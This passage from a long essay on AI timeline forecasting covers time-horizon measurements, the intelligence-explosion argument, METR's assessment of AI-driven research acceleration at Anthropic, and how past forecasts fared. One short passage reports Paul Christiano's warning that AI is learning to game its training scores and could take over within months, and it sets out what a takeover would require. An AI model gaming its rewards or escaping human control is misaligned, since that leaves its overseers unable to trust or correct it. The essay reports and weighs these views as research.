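That same month the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the horizons behind these forecasts are far too long. He calculated 80% horizons from figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how often AI agents complete real tasks inside each company. The horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the newest models on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times longer. By this measure, the original AI 2027 scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

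By itself, a 33-fold gap delays the date by only about 20 months, since it amounts to about five doublings of four months each. Naam makes this point too, but puts more weight on a second finding, that between June and October 2026 the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027 would imply.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports more encouraging results for the same work. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two figures gives a rough time horizon for that month.

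| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 18 months |

Two points are weak support for a curve, and the 80% horizons lie well below the range of the data. But the October figure agrees with Naam's, and the table suggests how both accounts could be right. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks they had usually failed, without becoming much more reliable on short ones. METR's 50% and 80% trends have run nearly parallel, so forecasters have had little reason to care which one they extend. On real work the choice could matter a lot, because going from 16 minutes to one work-year takes 12.9 doublings, which is a little over four years at four months each and about 19 years at 18 months each.

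The later date may not be reliable. METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose what to give their agents, and they may choose harder work as the agents improve. A change in the mix of work could also change the average success rate without any change in the agents, which completed 79% of the tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code to run models for users.

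If the present horizon changes, the required horizon has to change too. Lifland set the requirement at ten years on METR's scale largely because he expected real work to be harder than the test. An AI with a 2,000-hour horizon on real work would be far more capable than one with the same horizon on METR's tasks, and a much shorter real-work horizon might be enough to automate a company's coding. Using Naam's 16 minutes as the present horizon while keeping the old requirement counts the messiness of real work twice.

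The commentator Richard Hanania, who had been arguing against forecasts of very rapid change, supported Naam's argument in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*. The Redwood Research post, written several months before Naam's, had put the gap between METR's tasks and typical tasks inside AI companies at only a factor of two or three, and reported no sign that it was growing quickly. That estimate was for 50% horizons, which may explain part of the difference.

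Other measurements suggest that the gap depends on how easily a computer can check the work. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR extended the tests to much longer tasks and to some that call for judgement (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Growth on some abilities was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked AIs to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the tests useful. A superhuman AI researcher would need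 that skill, though an automated coder might not, because much of a coder's work comes with a test to pass.

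## How forecasters get from human-level to superhuman AI

Forecasters who predict when AI will automate coding must separately estimate when superintelligence will follow. They call the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence "takeoff", and their estimates of its length range from a few months to several decades. Those who expect a short takeoff rely mainly on the argument that AI that can do AI research will help build better AI, which will then do the research faster.

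### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in four steps:

1. An "ultraintelligent machine" is one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
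3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, so there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left people far behind.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth does not follow from the third. Suppose the machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Each machine is better than the last, but none is more than about 21% better than the original. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the fourth step as a question about returns, meaning how much more intelligence a machine gains from the intelligence it puts into improving itself.

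Good also set the starting point higher than the argument needs. The process could begin once AI is as good as people at AI research, even if it is still worse at law or comedy. This is why many forecasters now first estimate when AI will become superhuman at AI research, and then when superintelligence will arrive.

I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and the website Boys Who Cried AI lists this among failed predictions. He clearly underestimated how hard the machine would be to build. But he expected the intelligence explosion to begin only once the machine existed, so the missed date is no evidence about whether an explosion would follow.

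### What AI researchers expect

In a survey in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked how soon superintelligence would follow a machine that could carry out most professions as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that it would follow within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. The most-cited AI authors gave lower chances, 5% and 50%.

AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2022, starting from its own, more demanding definition of HLMI. The median answers were a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues described a version of Good's argument in which AI does nearly all research, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. Just over half of the respondents gave the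 argument at least about an even chance of being broadly right.

These answers are consistent if researchers find the feedback loop plausible but expect it to take years to get going. They are weak evidence about its speed, because most respondents study how to make particular systems work, and few have had reason to think about how adding researchers affects research output.

### A simple model of the feedback loop

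Economists who study research can make Good's fourth step precise. Suppose AI does all the research on a company's AI software and the company buys no new chips. Better software then lets the same chips do more research. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

1. To double efficiency once, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
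2. After each doubling, the AI does research twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, but the AI works twice as fast, so each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes a little over four and the third takes three. The endless series of doublings takes about 20 months in total, or 3.4 times as long as the first doubling.

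| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | About 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3 years 2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 1 year 8 months |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold in every row. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, even though AI is doing all the work.

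Ideas get harder to find at every value of r in the table, since each doubling needs more research than the last. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't rule out an explosion unless it shows that they are getting harder faster than the AI workforce grows.

Infinitely many doublings in 20 months are impossible on a fixed number of chips, so r must eventually fall. titotal found the same flaw in the superexponential curve for time horizons. A takeoff that starts with r at 2 might end after three doublings or after thirty, and past data can't show which.

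The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. Suppose that doubling the AI workforce without adding chips multiplies research output by only 2^a, where a is less than 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if a × r is more than 1. If r is 2, the explosion becomes steady exponential growth when a is 0.5, and progress slows when a is 0.3.

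A company also usually has to train a new AI before it can benefit fully from a better method, and a large training run lasts months. When the AI Futures Project added this delay to its model in August 2026, very fast takeoffs became less likely in its results. On the other hand, the simple model assumes a fixed number of chips, but companies are buying more every year and AI could help design better ones.

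Even an accurate model of efficiency wouldn't give a date for superintelligence, because nobody knows how many doublings separate an AI that matches the best human researchers from one that is far better than people at everything. Lifland and colleagues cite a toy model by Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies takeoff, which puts superintelligence about a year away. That result is conditional on a "software-only singularity", in which better software alone keeps research accelerating. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is over whether that would happen.

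### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For a long time forecasters had little more than programmers' impressions of how much AI was speeding up AI research. On 5 November 2026 Tom Cunningham and three colleagues at METR published much better evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff had worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment at length, reports that their evidence included test scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, internal surveys, counts of code written, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

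The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025 the score grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

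METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. The 80% estimate is much less certain than the measurement of the acceleration itself, and other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

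Most of the gain came from people using AI as an assistant rather than from AI working alone. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research (reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Its researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

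There are also reasons to think the estimate is too high. The index covers tasks that a computer can easily mark, and Epoch AI found most of the recent acceleration in such tasks. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, which would make the estimate too low.

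The scores of unreleased models matter a great deal here. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone can be read as showing a single jump, at Mythos, with much the same rate of progress before and after. Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

A doubled pace is good evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but it doesn't establish the value of r. A company that hands more and more of its research to AI will speed up for a while even if r is below 1. Forecasters could tell whether r is above 1 only once AI was doing nearly all the work, by seeing whether progress kept accelerating.

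### Why the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. According to Mowshowitz, Lifland's median had been about 2030.

The forecasters first separated AI's contribution to the speedup from other causes. If the pace of progress has risen by 90% and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, then AI alone has sped up progress about 1.7-fold (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Progress also depends on computing power, so adding researchers raises the pace less than proportionally. If doubling the research workforce raises it by only about 40%, AI's contribution is equivalent to a 2.9-fold increase in the workforce.

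Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the group's, their model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%. The new estimate also put progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though in August they had judged that progress was behind it.

They then tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
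|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the capabilities index adds to productivity | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
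| Rerun the AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

In the last method, the forecasters use the model to simulate many futures and keep only those in which AI is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date in these futures is February 2027, partly because in most of them AI has already reached the research taste of a median human researcher. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the dates moved later, because matching both figures implies slower growth than in most of the futures they had kept.

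This is a standard way to learn from evidence, but it works badly when the model is wrong. If the evidence had less than a 4% chance under the model, the model's assumptions may be wrong, and the few simulations that match the evidence may do so for the wrong reasons. The group looked for an explanation and reached no strong conclusion. The simpler methods avoid this problem, but most extend trends of a year or less at one company, and some of those trends rely on its employees' self-reports.

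The group expected the next step to follow quickly, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz thought they were right to move their dates earlier, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warned that small changes in the rate of acceleration can make such dates much earlier or later.

### Patel and Christiano

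Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

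METR's assessment was one reason, and mathematics was another. In 2023 AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 it solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research is surprisingly similar to the kind of mathematics AI does best. In both, anyone persistent enough to try a very large number of approaches can find many results.

The comparison is strongest where researchers can test an idea cheaply, for example by training a small model and measuring how well it predicts text, and weaker for ideas that work only at full scale. A computer can check a proof at little cost, but testing a new way to train a frontier model can take months and hundreds of millions of dollars.

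In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what he described. Patel's forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than most jobs, and on automated researchers then removing AI's remaining weaknesses. He had argued for a year and a half that AI's inability to learn on the job limits its usefulness, and he still thinks it is wrong to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

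Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, gave the most alarming forecast. In November 2026 he predicted very rapid progress very soon and, as Mowshowitz reports, said that AI could take over within six to twelve months. He also called for a pause. According to *'Sock puppets'*, an article in Forbes Australia, he expects harm mainly because training rewards AI for high scores instead of for helping people, and AI is learning to game the scoring.

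Forecasting when an AI might take over requires more than forecasting AI progress. For a takeover to happen, the AI has to be capable enough, its aims have to conflict with people's, and people have to fail to stop it. Someone could agree with Christiano about how fast AI is improving and still expect no takeover, or share his fears about training but expect the danger decades later than he does.

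### Reasons to expect a slower takeoff

Computing power is the most obvious limit. Suppose a company replaces a thousand researchers with a million equally good AIs but keeps the same chips. Each AI would have less than a thousandth of the computing power for experiments that each person had, because some of the chips would be needed to run the AIs. The AIs could design experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, but they couldn't all test their ideas on large models. Adding researchers also wouldn't make a three-month training run finish sooner.

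The same difficulty arises within each researcher's job. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher can at most double their output. An eightfold increase in code therefore doesn't mean an eightfold increase in research. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) considered what such an increase in their code could mean. If research depends heavily on work other than coding, the researchers would have moved their time to that work, and AI must have made coding at least 23 times faster for them to produce so much code. If extra code is more useful, a much smaller gain in coding speed would explain the same increase.

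METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that a lack of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. This is one of its less secure findings. METR's view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

A second objection is that AI progress is getting more expensive. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith summarises two versions. Naam argued in September 2026 that AI research has diminishing returns, so each gain in ability should speed up research by less than the last, and further acceleration would take exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimated a model of AI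 improving itself and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Both arguments are about r, and both are reasons to think an explosion is less likely. But rising costs alone don't show that r is below 1, because AI researchers could get cheaper faster than ideas get harder to find. Naam also said in September that there was no sign yet of an acceleration. METR has since reported an acceleration at Anthropic, based largely on data that Naam couldn't have seen.

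Dean Ball of OpenAI reports in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that some people doubted METR's findings, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both rivals of Anthropic. According to Ball, sceptics complained that the public version lacked rigour, or observed that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause of the acceleration. But a company also uses chips to run experiments and to run the AIs that assist its staff, so more spending could still explain part of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. If so, the acceleration would last only as long as the spending kept growing.

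Google DeepMind's results looked quite different from Anthropic's. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes the company's October report, which found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

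Google's leaders have sounded more impressed. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases. On 29 November, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

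The report and the remarks may both be accurate. If research is getting harder, a company may need more and more help from AI to keep a steady pace, and its leaders could truthfully call that help a major factor. Progress may also have sped up after October. The October report is still the better evidence about acceleration, because it describes a measured rate and because executives have reasons to sound optimistic when speaking to investors or journalists.

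Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a much slower path than Kokotajlo does. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation, a more demanding milestone, is 2040. Both told Patel that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that even Erdil's was high enough for governments to need a plan.

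Erdil and Kokotajlo differ more sharply about the coming year. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by the end of 2027, while Erdil expects AI that by then can beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

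## How accurate the forecasts have been

Nobody can yet check forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but since 2016 forecasters have also predicted dates for many smaller steps, and some of those dates have passed. In October 2026 Todd, a writer who sits on the LEAP panel, reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts came closer, and company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on jobs and economic output by now.

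### Researchers

The longest record comes from the AI Impacts surveys' 32 questions about narrower milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the 2016 answers with events up to 2023. By his grading, the researchers' median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

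The researchers who answered in 2022 did much worse. Nine of the milestones they were asked about had happened by 2023, all before the median forecast date, and eight before the date by which respondents gave them even a 10% chance of happening. Some had happened before the survey, such as a poker program beating champions in 2019, which the median respondent expected in 2027. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

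The result is lopsided partly because Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023, and none of the 2022 medians was earlier than 2024. At that point, the only errors he could find were forecasts that were too slow. The eight surprises are better evidence that the forecasts were too slow, because only about three of the 32 milestones should have come that early if the researchers' 10% dates had been well calibrated, though milestones that depend on the same language models tend to arrive together.

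Alexander suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for an easy or a hard task, whatever the current year is. That habit may have produced good dates in 2016 largely by luck. If respondents had named the same number of years in 2022 as in 2016, their forecasts would have moved six years later. The typical median moved three years later, halfway between that and keeping the same date. The researchers were also poor at guessing the order of events, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks they expected first and the tasks AI managed.

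Researchers' biggest miss was in mathematics. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, and in 2022 the median forecast was 2037. In December 2024, Todd reports, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. An OpenAI model solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, after working on it with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day.

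The researchers were therefore off by 28 years on a forecast less than two years old. They had put HLMI 12 years before the mathematics, so they evidently hadn't worked out one date from the other, and this error is not a good reason to bring their HLMI date forward by a similar amount.

### Superforecasters, specialists and the public

By autumn 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

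| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

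The specialists did better on all four questions, but the same improvement in language models decided all of them, so they are close to a single test. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The typical participant easily beat a sample of the educated public, but did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend.

Participants overestimated progress in at least one technology, hydrogen made with renewable electricity. It cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected more progress than superforecasters did, which made the AI specialists more accurate and the climate specialists less accurate. That makes it hard to tell how much of the AI specialists' success came from knowing more about AI.

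The LEAP panel's forecasts are newer, and events have overtaken several of them years early.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Experts: 75% in 2030. Public: 50% in 2030. Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025, depending on the source |
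| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The experts' and public's figures for FrontierMath come from Murphy and colleagues, and Todd supplies most of the rest.

Both benchmarks have flaws that affect the comparison. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, so part of the later rise may come from the corrections. But AI had already scored 40% by the end of 2025, more than Todd expected for the end of 2026. The lower result for LiveCodeBench Pro, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, is based on just 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, and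 each additional one would have raised its score by almost seven percentage points.

Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how fast a low score can rise. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 10% after another year and a half, while continued doubling gives 32%. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon. His forecast of six hours by the end of 2026, about twice the typical panelist's, still looked on track in October.

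In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median chances for the Millennium Prize problems were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. Panelists with low forecasts argued that such problems need deep new concepts that AI could not supply. Those with high forecasts often cited Google DeepMind's work on Navier–Stokes. Navier–Stokes was the first of the remaining problems that AI solved, though OpenAI reached a solution first.

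Some of the forecasts were low because of the rules for settling the question. It counts as a "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, reports that AI found the solution or gave substantial help. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so many panelists thought a "yes" by the early dates was almost impossible, however good AI became. They may still score well on the 2027 question, and the 10% probably understates how likely they thought AI was to succeed at the mathematics.

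### Independent forecasters and *AI 2027*

People who follow AI closely have predicted benchmark scores more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest. Most were fairly junior, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems. They overestimated the score on a test of fixing software bugs (forecast 88%, actual 80.9%) and underestimated it on a test of hacking skills (forecast 62%, actual 82%).

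Forecasters did well on FrontierMath partly because some of them answered after a new result came out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this score already exceeded the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Later respondents gave much higher answers.

Forecasts of AI's wider impact were less accurate, with some too low and others too high. The respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

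*AI 2027*'s own team graded the scenario, the most detailed of the public forecasts, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They expressed each result as a pace, where 100% means that events kept up with the scenario and 50% means that they moved half as fast. In February, they put the overall pace at about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%, but they considered that a worse measure. In July, with more data, they raised the overall figure to about 75%. They thought most of the scenario's qualitative descriptions, such as AI agents that were impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, were on schedule.

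The scenario, published in April 2025, put the passage from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 32 to 51 months, giving a range of December 2027 to July 2029. At 75%, the range is August 2027 to December 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, which moved their own range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

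The individual grades vary widely. The scenario predicted that AI's score on the same bug-fixing test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and the gap between actual and predicted revenue has since widened. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but by Todd's count Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

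Progress on time horizons ran at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of the team's April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve the team published, which contained an error. Judging the forecast by the published curve is fairer to readers, since that is the one they saw, but the model's run is a better guide to whether the team's reasoning was sound.

### Company leaders

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions, five of which had reached their deadlines by September 2026. The only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were misses, and they show how much a forecast's grade can depend on its wording.

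Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in November 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He called it obvious that "within five years, deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he added that it might take ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists, so the advice was wrong. The forecast itself was about performance. AI can now match radiologists at spotting some conditions on scans, but that is only part of their work. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

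In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". That December he called it "increasingly likely" by the end of 2025, which Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported without the hedge. One miss doesn't refute a forecast that something will probably happen, and Musk didn't say how to test whether AI was smarter. By the end of 2025 AI could recall more facts than anyone alive, but it still failed at many jobs that ordinary people do, so he was wrong if "smarter" means better all round.

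Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing "90% of the code" within three to six months. If he meant all the world's code, the forecast had clearly failed by that September. In October he said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. However, the newsletter Telling the Future put AI's share of Anthropic's new code at 80% in May 2026, so even his claim about Anthropic is doubtful unless the two figures cover different code. Writing 90% of the code would also not have meant doing 90% of the programming, because people still decided what to build and checked the results.

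Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The ledger also lists this as a miss. Programmers adopted agents quickly, but other workers mostly did not. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year.

Todd judges company leaders much more kindly. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. By that rule, Amodei would have had until September 2026. The ledger uses the dates people stated, and it collects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Leaders have also made correct forecasts. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

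The forecasters' most important claims cannot be judged yet. In January 2025 Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", so his forecast has about a year left.

### From benchmarks to AGI

Accuracy on near-term milestones does not appear to be a good guide to when AGI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found that respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted 2025 slightly better than the rest, by a margin that could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-term accuracy was also unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was this century.

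Forecasters give different dates partly because they disagree about what benchmarks measure. Lifland and Erdil both expect test scores to rise quickly, but Erdil's dates are later because he thinks more of the work will remain once AI systems score highly.

Suppose a listener trusts three forecasters equally. Ann expects benchmark scores to rise fast and AGI to come by 2030. Ben expects the same scores but puts AGI after 2045. Carl expects scores to rise slowly and also puts AGI after 2045. The scores then rise fast, which Ann and Ben had each given a 50% chance and Carl 5%. The listener should now give Ann and Ben a 48% chance each of being right, and Carl 5%. The probability of the early date has risen from 33% to 48%, but it can't get above 50% however many more benchmarks AI passes, because Ben's forecast gains as much support as Ann's.

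The record since 2016 counts against the views of people like Carl, including many superforecasters and members of the public, but it does little to settle the argument between Ann and Ben.

RE-Bench shows why Ben's view is possible. By the end of 2025, AI had scored 1.13 on this benchmark, above the baseline of 1 set by human experts, but nobody had automated AI research. Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many things going on at once.

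The small effects on jobs and output also fit Ben's view, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone who expects AGI by 2030 could also have expected little effect by 2026. Todd did, writing in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while. Revenue fits Ben's view less well, because customers pay for what they find useful and nearly every group underestimated how much they would pay. But $100 billion a year is less than 0.1% of world output, so revenue can exceed every forecast long before the effect appears in national statistics.

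Forecasters would learn more from questions that people like Ann and Ben disagree about, such as how much of a job AI will be able to do unsupervised by a given year.

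## Whether hopes, jobs and communities shape the dates

Benchmark results do little to settle when AGI will arrive, so forecasters rely heavily on judgement, which their hopes, jobs and communities may influence. Critics have suggested that people pick dates that fall within their own lifetimes, protect their reputations, suit their employers or match what their friends believe.

### Dates within the predictor's lifetime

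In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. Maes collected all the public predictions she could find of when this would be possible, and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn 70. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who described the talk in a book, the two years matched for every predictor. Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data.

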